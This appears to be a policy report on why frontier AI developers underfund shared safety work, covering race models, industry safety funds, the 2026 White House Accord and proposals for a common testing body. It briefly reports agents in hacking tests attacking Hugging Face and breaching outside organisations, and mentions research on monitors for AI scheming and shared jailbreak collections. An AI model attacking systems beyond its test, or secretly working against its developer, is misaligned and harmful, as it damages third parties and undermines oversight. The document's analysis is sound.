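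Governments are also tempted to spend a large fund on something else. American phone customers pay a charge for emergency call services, and the Federal Communications Commission found that states diverted about $200 million of the roughly $3 billion they collected in 2019. The commission publishes the names of those states, and federal law bars them from certain grants, yet some have continued to divert money for years. Keeping the money outside the general budget is a stronger safeguard, and so is a legal duty to return what is left. The oil fund keeps a separate account for each major spill and has repaid £38.3 million of the £78 million it collected for the *Nakhodka*, a tanker that broke up off Japan in 1997.

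Finally, a levy can continue after its purpose has disappeared. From 1983, American nuclear operators paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards a national store for radioactive waste. The government moved to abandon the chosen site, Yucca Mountain, in 2010 but kept collecting about $750 million a year until a court order ended the charge in 2014. By then the fund held about $30 billion, and the country still has no permanent store. If the levy had been tied to progress on the store, with refunds if work stopped, it would have ended sooner and given the government a reason to build.

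## Why AI developers underpay for common safety measures

None of the levies described so far falls on AI companies. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, decide for themselves how much to spend on safety. Much of what they could buy would also protect their competitors and the public.

### Which measures are shared

A developer that makes its product more reliable keeps most of the benefit. If its model invents fewer facts, the developer sells more and competitors gain nothing. When a developer publishes alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, the benefits are largely shared. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, and other developers later used versions of it without paying for the original work.

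| Measure | Who else benefits | What the payer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of its own product | Its customers | Most of the benefit, through sales |
| Protecting its models from theft | Anyone a thief might harm | Its trade secrets |
| Published alignment research | All developers and the public | Reputation and a short head start |
| Common tests for dangerous abilities | Developers, governments and customers | Test results and certificates |
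| Incident reporting | Developers that could make the same mistake | Very little |
| Repairing widely used software | Everyone who uses it | Safety of its own systems |

Of the common safety measures, developers have the least private incentive to report incidents. A developer already knows what went wrong in its own laboratory, so it learns nothing from its own report, while rivals learn from it and lawyers may use it as evidence. The developer benefits only if others report too. With software repair, a developer whose model finds a flaw in a widely used program can fix it for everyone but can't charge them for it, which is the problem Heartbleed exposed.

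### Two layers of failure

Suppose a safety measure would save each of three developers 40 million dollars and everyone else a combined 400 million. It is worth 120 million to the developers together and 520 million to society as a whole.

If a common safety measure costs 60 million and would save each of three developers 40 million, no developer will pay for it alone, because that would mean spending 60 million to save 40 million. The three should split the cost, since each would then spend 20 million to save 40 million. The five towns faced the same problem, and an assurance contract or a club could solve it.

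If the measure costs 200 million, the developers will not agree to fund it, however they divide the bill, because it is worth only 120 million to them collectively. Yet it is worth 520 million to society as a whole, so funding it would produce a net gain of 320 million.

| Cost (millions) | Who would pay |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | A single developer |
| 40 to 120 | The developers, if they cooperate |
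| 120 to 520 | Nobody, unless outsiders contribute or developers bear more of the outsiders' losses |
| Over 520 | Nobody, and rightly so |

Free riding among developers explains the second row, and the third row exists because most of the loss falls on people outside the industry. The amounts are invented, but cooperation within an industry achieves less when more of the harm falls on outsiders.

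### What rivalry adds

Developers share a hazard, as the towns do, but they also compete with one another. Suppose the measure costs only 30 million and brings each developer a benefit of 40 million, so that one developer would gain 10 million by paying for it alone. If the work takes engineers away from a new product and 15 million of profit goes to rivals, the developer's total cost rises to 45 million, which is more than its benefit, and it refuses. The measure would still cost the three developers together only 30 million, because the other two gain the 15 million that the first one loses.

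*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model of this idea. Several teams race to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. That level is the probability that the team's AI will be harmless if the team wins, but it is also subtracted from the team's speed.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, the stronger one leads by 0.3, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win with a level just under 0.2, and would rather do that than lose. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own level to 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If each team valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader could choose a level of 0.6 without giving the other team a reason to undercut it.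 In this model, danger can also increase when teams know more about one another's abilities.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much rivalry speeds up development under one set of assumptions. In Gan's model, three developers each divide their computing power among making AI more capable, researching safety and serving customers. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any developer wipes out the value of all three.

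Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. But a developer that finishes a month sooner gains about 2.75 per cent of what it has at stake: 0.25 percentage points from earning income earlier and 2.5 from better odds of winning commercial leadership. The developer also ignores two-thirds of the loss that its extra speed causes the industry, because that part falls on its two rivals (the hazard externality). It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard by about 0.083, or three times 2.75 per cent.

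Under a common rule, all three developers must devote the same share of compute to capability research, the share that maximises their combined value. No developer gains a head start, and the share reflects the loss to all three, so a cut of only 0.0025 justifies a month's delay.

| | Compute for capability research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
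| No hazard externality, but still a contest | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but still a hazard externality | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37-month figure follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the rest of the table gives the paper's own results. Blame is hard to divide between the contest and the hazard externality because the effect of removing one depends on whether the other is still present. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between 75 and 6 per cent, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39 per cent of that gap. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent. Each force magnifies the other, since a developer that ignores two-thirds of the harm also needs a much smaller prize to justify racing.

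Safety requirements reduce the risk of catastrophe much less without a common rule on speed. In Gan's model, making every developer raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75.0 to 53.6 per cent, or to 4.1 per cent if there is also a common rule on speed. Without that rule, developers respond by raising their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of compute, leaving none for customers. Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026 to leave the race as fast as before for the same reason.

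Restraint by one developer also achieves little. If one cuts its capability research to the level the common rule would set, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

### Where these numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, then calculates how strongly the prize must depend on speed for them to do so. The contest therefore looks powerful partly because Gan chose the developers' speed in advance and set the strength of the contest to match. Gan acknowledges this in the paper.

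The results also depend on other assumptions. One is that commercial leadership accounts for half the industry's value. If it accounted for a quarter, with nothing else changed, racing would carry a 49 per cent risk instead of 75 per cent. Another is the risk at full speed. If that risk is 25 per cent, the average share of the gap that the contest explains falls from 65 to 44 per cent. If it is below about 12 per cent, no prize can make developers settle on the assumed level of research. This is awkward because Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though the surveys asked about something broader than the risk of a takeoff at full speed.

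The 69-month figure is not a forecast or a proposal either. Developers reach it by cutting capability research almost to nothing and relying on computing power that doubles every six months. If the rule could delay completion by no more than a year, the period would last 30 months and the risk would be 47 per cent.

Gan's common rule also solves only the first layer of the problem, because it counts what the three companies would lose in a catastrophe but not what anyone else would. A rule that counted outsiders' losses would normally be stricter.

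### When rivals hold back

Companies that care only about profit may still restrain themselves. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse two firms that can change speed at any time and see what the other does. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate. The firms are safe as long as neither exceeds it, but if either does, both risk a disaster that ends their profits for good.

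Suppose a firm's profit rises at a rate α when it develops at full speed and falls at a rate β when its rival does. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, and assume the hazard rate above the threshold is a constant λ. The firms then behave as follows.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), they race.
- If λ lies between that value and (1 − g)α, they may race or keep pace with safety.
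- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

Suppose α is 0.6 a year, β is 0.4 and g is one-half. The two dividing lines are then 10 and 30 per cent a year. At a hazard rate of 20 per cent, both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety, but each will race if it expects the other to race regardless. This is a coordination problem like that of the airlines screening baggage. At 9 per cent, both firms prefer to race because faster growth in profits outweighs the danger to them, so a better agreement between them would change nothing. People outside the two firms might still prefer that they not race.

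Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a firm may learn only after a delay that its rival has abandoned restraint. By then the rival has a lead it can keep. Fudenberg and Koh show that, between the two dividing lines, firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough. With the figures above and a discount rate of 30 per cent, their formula gives a limit of about six months when the hazard rate is 12 per cent, 15 months when it is 15 per cent, and nearly three years when it is 20 per cent.

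This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that knowing more about rivals can be dangerous. Their model differs mainly in timing. Each team chooses once, so it can use the information only to judge how much safety it must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival's move, and the prospect of a response discourages the first move. Real developers can respond to one another, so the second model seems closer to their situation, though it has only two firms and assumes that each observes the other's progress accurately after the delay.

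### What a common fund would be worth

Neither Gan's model nor Fudenberg and Koh's includes payments into a common fund. In Gan's model, each developer spends a fixed share of its own compute on safety, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, safety advances at its own rate and nobody pays for it. Both models explain why developers go too fast, but they support conclusions about joint funding only indirectly.

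Fudenberg and Koh's formulas can be used to calculate what faster safety progress would be worth. In the example, two firms that keep pace with safety are each worth five times their current annual profit. If joint research raised g from 0.5 to 0.6, each would be worth about 5.6 times its annual profit, regardless of who paid. If the research cost 0.8 of one firm's annual profit, neither firm would fund it alone, because each would gain less than 0.6, even though the two together would gain 1.1. Free riding can therefore arise even between firms that have stopped racing.

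Developers may still find it easier to agree to pay into a fund than to slow down. Shared research helps the rival as much as the payer, but funding it need not erase the payer's lead, whereas a month's delay does. Much of this advantage is lost if the fund takes compute or scarce researchers away from product development.

### Who gives up the compute

Safety research uses chips that could otherwise serve customers or improve the next model. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether those chips should come from customer service or from development. The paper models a single developer with no rivals, whose regulator limits both the loss of service to customers and the delay to development. It therefore examines what a developer gives up for safety research rather than why companies avoid paying for it.

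If customers give up compute worth 11.5 per cent of the services they would receive during the takeoff period, a steady safety share of about 15 per cent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. Spending most of that compute early lowers it to 51 per cent, because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk. In the racing model, which uses the same assumptions about safety research, a share of 25 per cent lowers the risk only to 54 per cent, which suggests how much the developers' extra speed wastes.

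A developer gives up less by taking compute from customers than from capability research, provided customers can make good use of the compute that capability research releases at the end of the period. If they can't, or if capability research takes more than about 64 per cent of compute, capability research should contribute too. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock market filing that at least 73 per cent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the share for research may be below 64 per cent.

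Anthropic estimates, based on one week of rough labelling, that safety received about 6 per cent of its research compute. This estimate alone is not enough to tell whether the company spends too little on safety. But if Gan's rule applies, the money should come from capability research, which is what a developer in a race least wants to cut.

### Disputed dates

Forecasts of when AI will become dangerous range from a few years away to about 2050. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, depicted AI overtaking human researchers in 2027, though some of them have since moved their estimates later. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

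Others deny that the danger exists. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." The investor Marc Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error".

Such disagreement can stop a measure that every developer would help to fund if they all shared the earliest forecast. Suppose an accident would cost each developer 52 million dollars, and that companies discount the future at 10 per cent a year. Preventing the accident is worth 40 million to a developer that expects it in three years on average, 15 million to one that expects it in 24 years, around 2050, and nothing to one that dismisses the danger. These values add up to 55 million, so a measure that costs 60 million fails even if all three developers are honest and cooperate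 perfectly.

A late accident date gives a government less reason than a developer to refuse to fund the measure. On the same assumptions, everyone outside the industry would lose 520 million in the accident. A government that accepts the 24-year estimate but discounts at 3 per cent would value the measure at about 390 million to society as a whole, nearly twice the higher price of 200 million.

The time needed to prepare makes the dispute more urgent. Gan cites forecasts in which takeoff lasts a median of 9 to 18 months, although the slowest tenth of outcomes last at least 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecast. If a new safety method takes three years to develop, developers have to fund it before takeoff begins, when they have the least evidence about who is right. Shared tests could supply some of that evidence, but each developer would prefer that someone else pay for them, as each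 town would with the river survey.

Developers who disagree about the risk of catastrophe could still share the cost of incident reporting or software repair. For example, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades and that superintelligence is the wrong focus for policy, but they still favour measures that make society more resilient, including better monitoring of AI failures.

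Some developers underpay even though they don't doubt the hazard. Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If such a company underpays for a common measure, the reason is probably its rivals, its budget or the measure itself.

### Reasons to pay without being made to

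The argument that developers underpay depends on each developer's own stake being small compared with the cost, which may not be true of the largest companies. CBS News reports that investors expect Anthropic to be worth more than $1 trillion. A $60 million measure would pay for itself at such a company if it reduced the chance of losing that value by one in 17,000. An industry with one such company may be what Olson called a privileged group, in which the largest company pays for everyone.

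Customers also reward safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Accidents cost those firms money, so they train the model further on their own data. Competition pushes them to spend more on this than would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. Competition here has the opposite effect to the one in Gan's race. It favours safety when accidents are frequent and the firm bears the cost, but undermines it when the danger is rare and falls mostly on others.

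The developer at the top of the chain has a weaker incentive because its safety training helps every customer, but it recovers only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, charges a subscription, and has to quadruple its safety data to double its usefulness to customers. If customers also do some training, Tsoy's formula implies that the developer does a quarter of the safety training that would maximize the industry's profit. The customers would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result applies to errors such as bad advice or offensive replies.

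In a 2024 Canadian case, for example, a tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after a chatbot the airline had deployed misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers.

Developers also face lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. Earlier that year OpenAI had withdrawn an update within days because the update made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. In both cases OpenAI had strong reasons to act without waiting for competitors, but it was fixing its own product rather than contributing to a shared safety measure.

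Liability could encourage spending on shared measures as well. If courts made the three developers in the example pay for a fifth of outsiders' losses, the developers would bear 80 million of the 400 million. The measure would then be worth 200 million to them jointly, enough to break even at the higher price. It would be worth about 67 million to each, enough for one to fund the 60-million version alone. But a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and no court can compensate anyone for a catastrophe that nobody survives. It would also be difficult to prove which developer's neglect of a shared measure caused an accident.

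An accident at one company may hurt the others, as Three Mile Island hurt other American nuclear operators. If developers expected a serious accident anywhere to bring restrictions on all of them, each would save more by preventing one. If this raised each developer's saving from 40 to 70 million, any of them would gain by paying the full 60 million for a safety measure, but each might still wait to see whether a rival paid first.

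Anthropic's S-1 filing contains evidence both for and against the view that developers underpay for common safety measures. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes its warning that the company may need to withdraw or retrain models "at significant expense", which gives Anthropic a private reason to find faults early. According to Gan, the filing also states that Anthropic has delayed releases to let safety measures keep up. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow development only if the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that can improve itself. A filing meant to sell shares is an imperfect guide to what a company would pay for safety, and Mowshowitz thinks this one understates both the danger and Anthropic's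 willingness to bear real costs.

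## What AI developers have jointly paid for

Since 2023, AI developers have paid into common funds for safety through an industry body, a British research programme and grants for open-source software. These payments are better evidence of what a company will pay for shared safety than a filing meant to sell shares is.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on managing severe risks, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, and does not lobby. Member fees fund it, and members' representatives make up its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*.

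The Frontier Model Forum's fees are small. It collected $2 million in dues in the year to June 2024, spent about $1 million and made no grants from its own accounts, according to a copy of its tax return on Siviq. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports operating revenue of $3 million for fiscal 2025, or $500,000 per member if the six members shared it equally. The Forum's *Membership* criteria from 2024 also required companies to promise at least three years of financial support, which protects the budget if members suddenly lose interest.

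The members may have contributed more information than money. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to tell one another about flaws in their models, threats such as attempted thefts, and dangerous new capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary and open only to members. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards.

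This arrangement is a club whose members report their own failures and hear about other companies' failures in return. But a jailbreak that works on members' models may also work on those of xAI or a Chinese developer, which don't get the warning. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers. It has described what kinds of information its members exchange but not how much, so outsiders can't tell whether some members receive information but share little.

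### A research fund that is nearly spent

In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund to pay for independent research. The philanthropists were Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives the total as more than $10 million, and the annual report as $12 million. Neither separates the companies' contributions from the philanthropists'.

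The fund has awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in a first round that began in April 2024, and $5.2 million to 11 recipients in a second round in November 2025. One grant helped the non-profit SecureBio develop the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Any developer's safety team can use the test, so the companies don't each have to write their own. In the second round, Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming, in which an AI agent secretly works against its developer's intentions.

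The second round took about a year, from the request for proposals in late 2024 to the awards. During that year the fund's administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. A year is a long wait for research money if the takeoff period lasts only 9 to 18 months, as some forecasters expect.

The change also made the fund less independent. Meridian had no stake in the results, but the Forum's board includes employees of the companies whose models the researchers test. There is no public sign that the Forum has favoured projects that suit its members, and several second-round grants pay for research that could embarrass them. Still, a researcher who hopes for another grant now has more reason to avoid offending them.

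The two rounds add up to $9.2 million. That leaves between $0.8 million and $2.8 million, depending on which total for the fund is correct, less any running costs. This is enough for at most about six more grants of the second round's average size. The Frontier Model Forum intends to spend it on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. Its *Publications* list for September 2026 includes no news of the fund after December 2025, so the Forum appears not to have announced a third round or any new contributions.

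Researchers could have used more money. The 11 winning projects came from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Many of the others may have been weak, but if half of them deserved an average grant, funding them would have cost about $21 million, twice the fund's original size.

### Paying into other people's funds

Developers have also contributed to programmes they don't control. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund research on keeping AI systems under human control. In February 2026 OpenAI promised the programme $7.5 million, or £5.6 million. Microsoft also joined, and the new commitments brought the total to more than £27 million. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK-led effort to improve AI safety* reports that the programme has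 awarded grants to about 60 projects in eight countries, but gives no figure for Microsoft's share.

OpenAI provides about a fifth of the total, and governments, charities and other companies provide the rest. OpenAI has no say in which projects receive money, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, so its grant avoids the conflict of interest at the Forum's fund. The grant is also more than half the size of that fund, which suggests that the fund's backers could have afforded to give more.

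The largest company-only pool with a published total supports open-source software. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft owns GitHub and DeepMind is part of Google, so the money came from five corporate groups, an average of $2.5 million each. Two of the foundation's security programmes are using it to help maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after open-source programs, deal with reports of flaws.

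AI developers had helped create this problem. Their models made flaws much easier to find, but somebody still has to check each report and write a fix. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the team behind OpenSSL, the program with the Heartbleed flaw, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now receives roughly 70. In January 2026, the head of the data-transfer program cURL stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because so many of the reports were worthless. The grants therefore partly compensate maintainers for the extra work that AI companies and their customers had created for them.

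In the Linux Foundation's announcement, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, warned that "grant funding alone" won't solve the problem. A second scheme, Akrites, relies more on staff. In its open letter of 25 June 2026, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and 13 other organisations promised engineers, expertise and funding, but named no sum. If each of the 19 lent five engineers who cost $300,000 a year, the contribution would be worth $28.5 million a year, more than twice the March grants.

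Akrites also addresses duplication, which is common when each party acts alone on a best-shot problem. Linux creator Linus Torvalds complained in May 2026 that the project's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Under Akrites, one shared team will handle the reports and repair important programs that have no maintainer. The repairs are free for everyone, but participants can presumably learn of a flaw before the public does, which gives them a private reason to pay.

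| Scheme | Who pays | Cash | Other contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six developers | $3 million in fiscal 2025 | Staff time and information |
| AI Safety Fund, 2023 | Four developers and philanthropists | $10–12 million in total | |
| Alignment Project | Governments, charities and companies | Over £27 million in total, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | Some access to computing |
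| Linux Foundation grants, March 2026 | Five corporate groups | $12.5 million | |
| Akrites, June 2026 | 19 organisations | No sum in its open letter | Engineers and expertise |

### Credits and companies' own programmes

Individual companies have announced much larger sums for their own programmes. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software. The company promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, but only $4 million in cash donations to open-source security groups.

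A credit costs the company less than its face value, because the company pays only for the computing. It can also attract future customers. A credit is as good as cash for some work, such as when a maintainer wants to scan a program with an AI model. But the main shortage in open source is of people to make repairs, and credits don't pay their salaries. Quincy Castro, the head of security at the software company Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had used frontier models to find vulnerabilities that they were "not equipped to fix".

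Microsoft's GitHub runs a separate fund for open-source projects and added $5.5 million to it in March 2026. Particle.news' *Tech Giants Commit $12.5 Million to Linux Foundation Effort* describes the addition as a mix of funding and credits for Microsoft's cloud service, without giving the proportions. Counting the $5.5 million with the joint grants would overstate how much cash was given and how much was funded jointly.

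IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat committed $5 billion to Lightwell, a project to secure the open-source software that Red Hat's business customers use. This is 400 times the Linux Foundation grants. The two sums pay for different things, but the difference in size fits the theory of club goods, because Red Hat can charge its customers for protection, while nobody can charge everyone who uses the internet. The charitable foundation that controls OpenAI has promised $25 billion for health research and for making society resilient to AI. One organisation will decide how to spend that money, and the promise covers much more than AI safety.

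### Seventeen minutes of capital spending

Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had combined revenue of about $520 billion in 2023. Even if the four founding companies had paid for the whole AI Safety Fund, they would have contributed about $1 for every $43,000 of that revenue.

Developers' joint cash contributions for 2026 with published amounts are $12.5 million for open-source software, OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project and the Forum's fees. They total $23 million if the fees stayed at $3 million. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, mostly on data centres, which works out to $23 million every 17 minutes.

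The comparison shows that developers could afford to pay more, but an estimate of what the protection would cost is a better guide to whether they should. In 2022, before AI models began to find flaws in large numbers, the Open Source Security Foundation's plan was priced at about $150 million, twelve times the March 2026 grants. The combined budget also looks small beside the $1 billion that four oil companies pledged for containing blowouts, although building ships and undersea equipment costs more than most research.

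These figures also leave out most of what developers spend on safety. Companies rarely publish their internal safety budgets, though Anthropic has estimated that safety received about 6 per cent of its research compute. A developer that spent $5 billion a year on research compute and used 6 per cent of it for safety would be spending $300 million on safety, or 13 times all the joint cash. Some of this internal work helps everyone when the developer publishes it. A small common budget is therefore weak evidence that companies neglect safety, but much better evidence that they prefer to pay for work they control.

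### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, in which the signatories agree that every company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely". Each promises to

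- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure that they don't break into computer systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work;
- hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check them as well;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all of this.

None of these commitments creates a common fund. The signatories also promise to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, which costs them little beyond staff time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they don't agree on a common auditor or testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of the terms as "police yourselves".

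The accord could still reduce the risk to others. A company that stops its model from attacking strangers' computers protects those strangers whether or not it pays into a fund. Signing together may also help, as an assurance contract does, by reassuring each company that it won't be the only one paying for audits. But an assurance contract binds its members once enough have joined, and nobody can enforce the accord. Its membership is also incomplete. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Forum, did not sign, although Nvidia and xAI signed as non-members.

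When AI developers pay for audits separately, auditors may each develop their own version of the same test, although different tests can catch different faults. More seriously, an auditor that depends on a company for its income has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so the results can't be attributed to the pool alone, but they suggest that AI developers would get more honest audits if they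 paid for them jointly.

### After the summer's incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for much of the industry. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. If shared safety tends to be funded after disasters, these incidents should have made developers more willing to contribute.

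The developers' clearest response was to spend money and hold back their own work individually. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. These steps were probably expensive. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's revenue had passed $40 billion a year. At that rate it takes in $23 million in about five hours, so a two-week pause could easily cost it more than all the joint cash for the year.

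There is much less evidence of new joint funding. On 27 July, eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Nvidia introduced the Open Secure AI Alliance. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that this group of technology companies will promote safety and security. In September the alliance joined the Linux Foundation to build what the Linux Foundation (2026) calls a "shared, open defense stack". The timing is consistent with a reaction to the attack, but the alliance may instead have continued a trend, since four other coalitions to protect open-source software, including Akrites, had formed in May and June. Its creation is also stronger evidence of companies' willingness to organise than of how much they will pay.

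In the autumn, the Frontier Model Forum responded to growing cyber risks by releasing a common scale for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is, based on what it lets an attacker do and how easy it is to find and use. Security experts from the member companies helped write the scale, according to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The scale could stop companies from wasting effort on minor flaws, but the Forum announced no new money with it.

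Taxpayers are also paying for some of the protection. In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that will collect reports of software flaws and speed up repairs. Private companies are expected to take part, but the White House said the programme would use existing federal resources.

Most of the pooled money that developers have announced so far came before the summer's incidents. After the incidents, companies took individual precautions. One reason may be that the incidents exposed failures in each company's own controls. A common fund would not have configured Anthropic's tests correctly, and the companies were right to fix such faults themselves. Another reason is that nobody has made joint payment a condition of doing business. Oil companies needed access to containment equipment before they could drill in deep water again, whereas an AI developer can release a model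 without contributing to any shared safety measure.

It may also be too early to judge, because the accord came less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face. Nuclear operators took nine months to found INPO after Three Mile Island. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, which would be about as quick as the nuclear operators were.

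## Proposals to make AI developers pay

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed that frontier developers pay for a common testing body. Other proposals would make each developer hire its own evaluators, buy insurance or pay a tax. The proposals differ most in what the money would fund and in what a developer would lose by refusing.

| Proposal | Who pays | Base | Who controls the money | What it buys | If a developer refuses |
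|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly frontier developers | Not specified | A board with an independent majority | Common tests | Nothing at first; later, no US release |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Presumably its founders | None published | Not settled | Standards, perhaps tests | Not settled |
| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | Each developer | The evaluator's price | Each developer | Checks on its own models | Penalties based on revenue |
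| Compulsory insurance | Each developer | A premium | The insurer | Compensation and inspections | No permission to release |
| Levy on computing or revenue | Each developer | Computing power or sales | A government or public fund | Research and common tests | The state collects anyway |

### A testing body that developers pay for

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a body to test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokerage firms and is overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before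 it could be sold in the United States.

Hassabis writes that the body would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to pay for skilled staff and a lot of computing power. He gives no formula for dividing the cost. He told Axios that independent experts should hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

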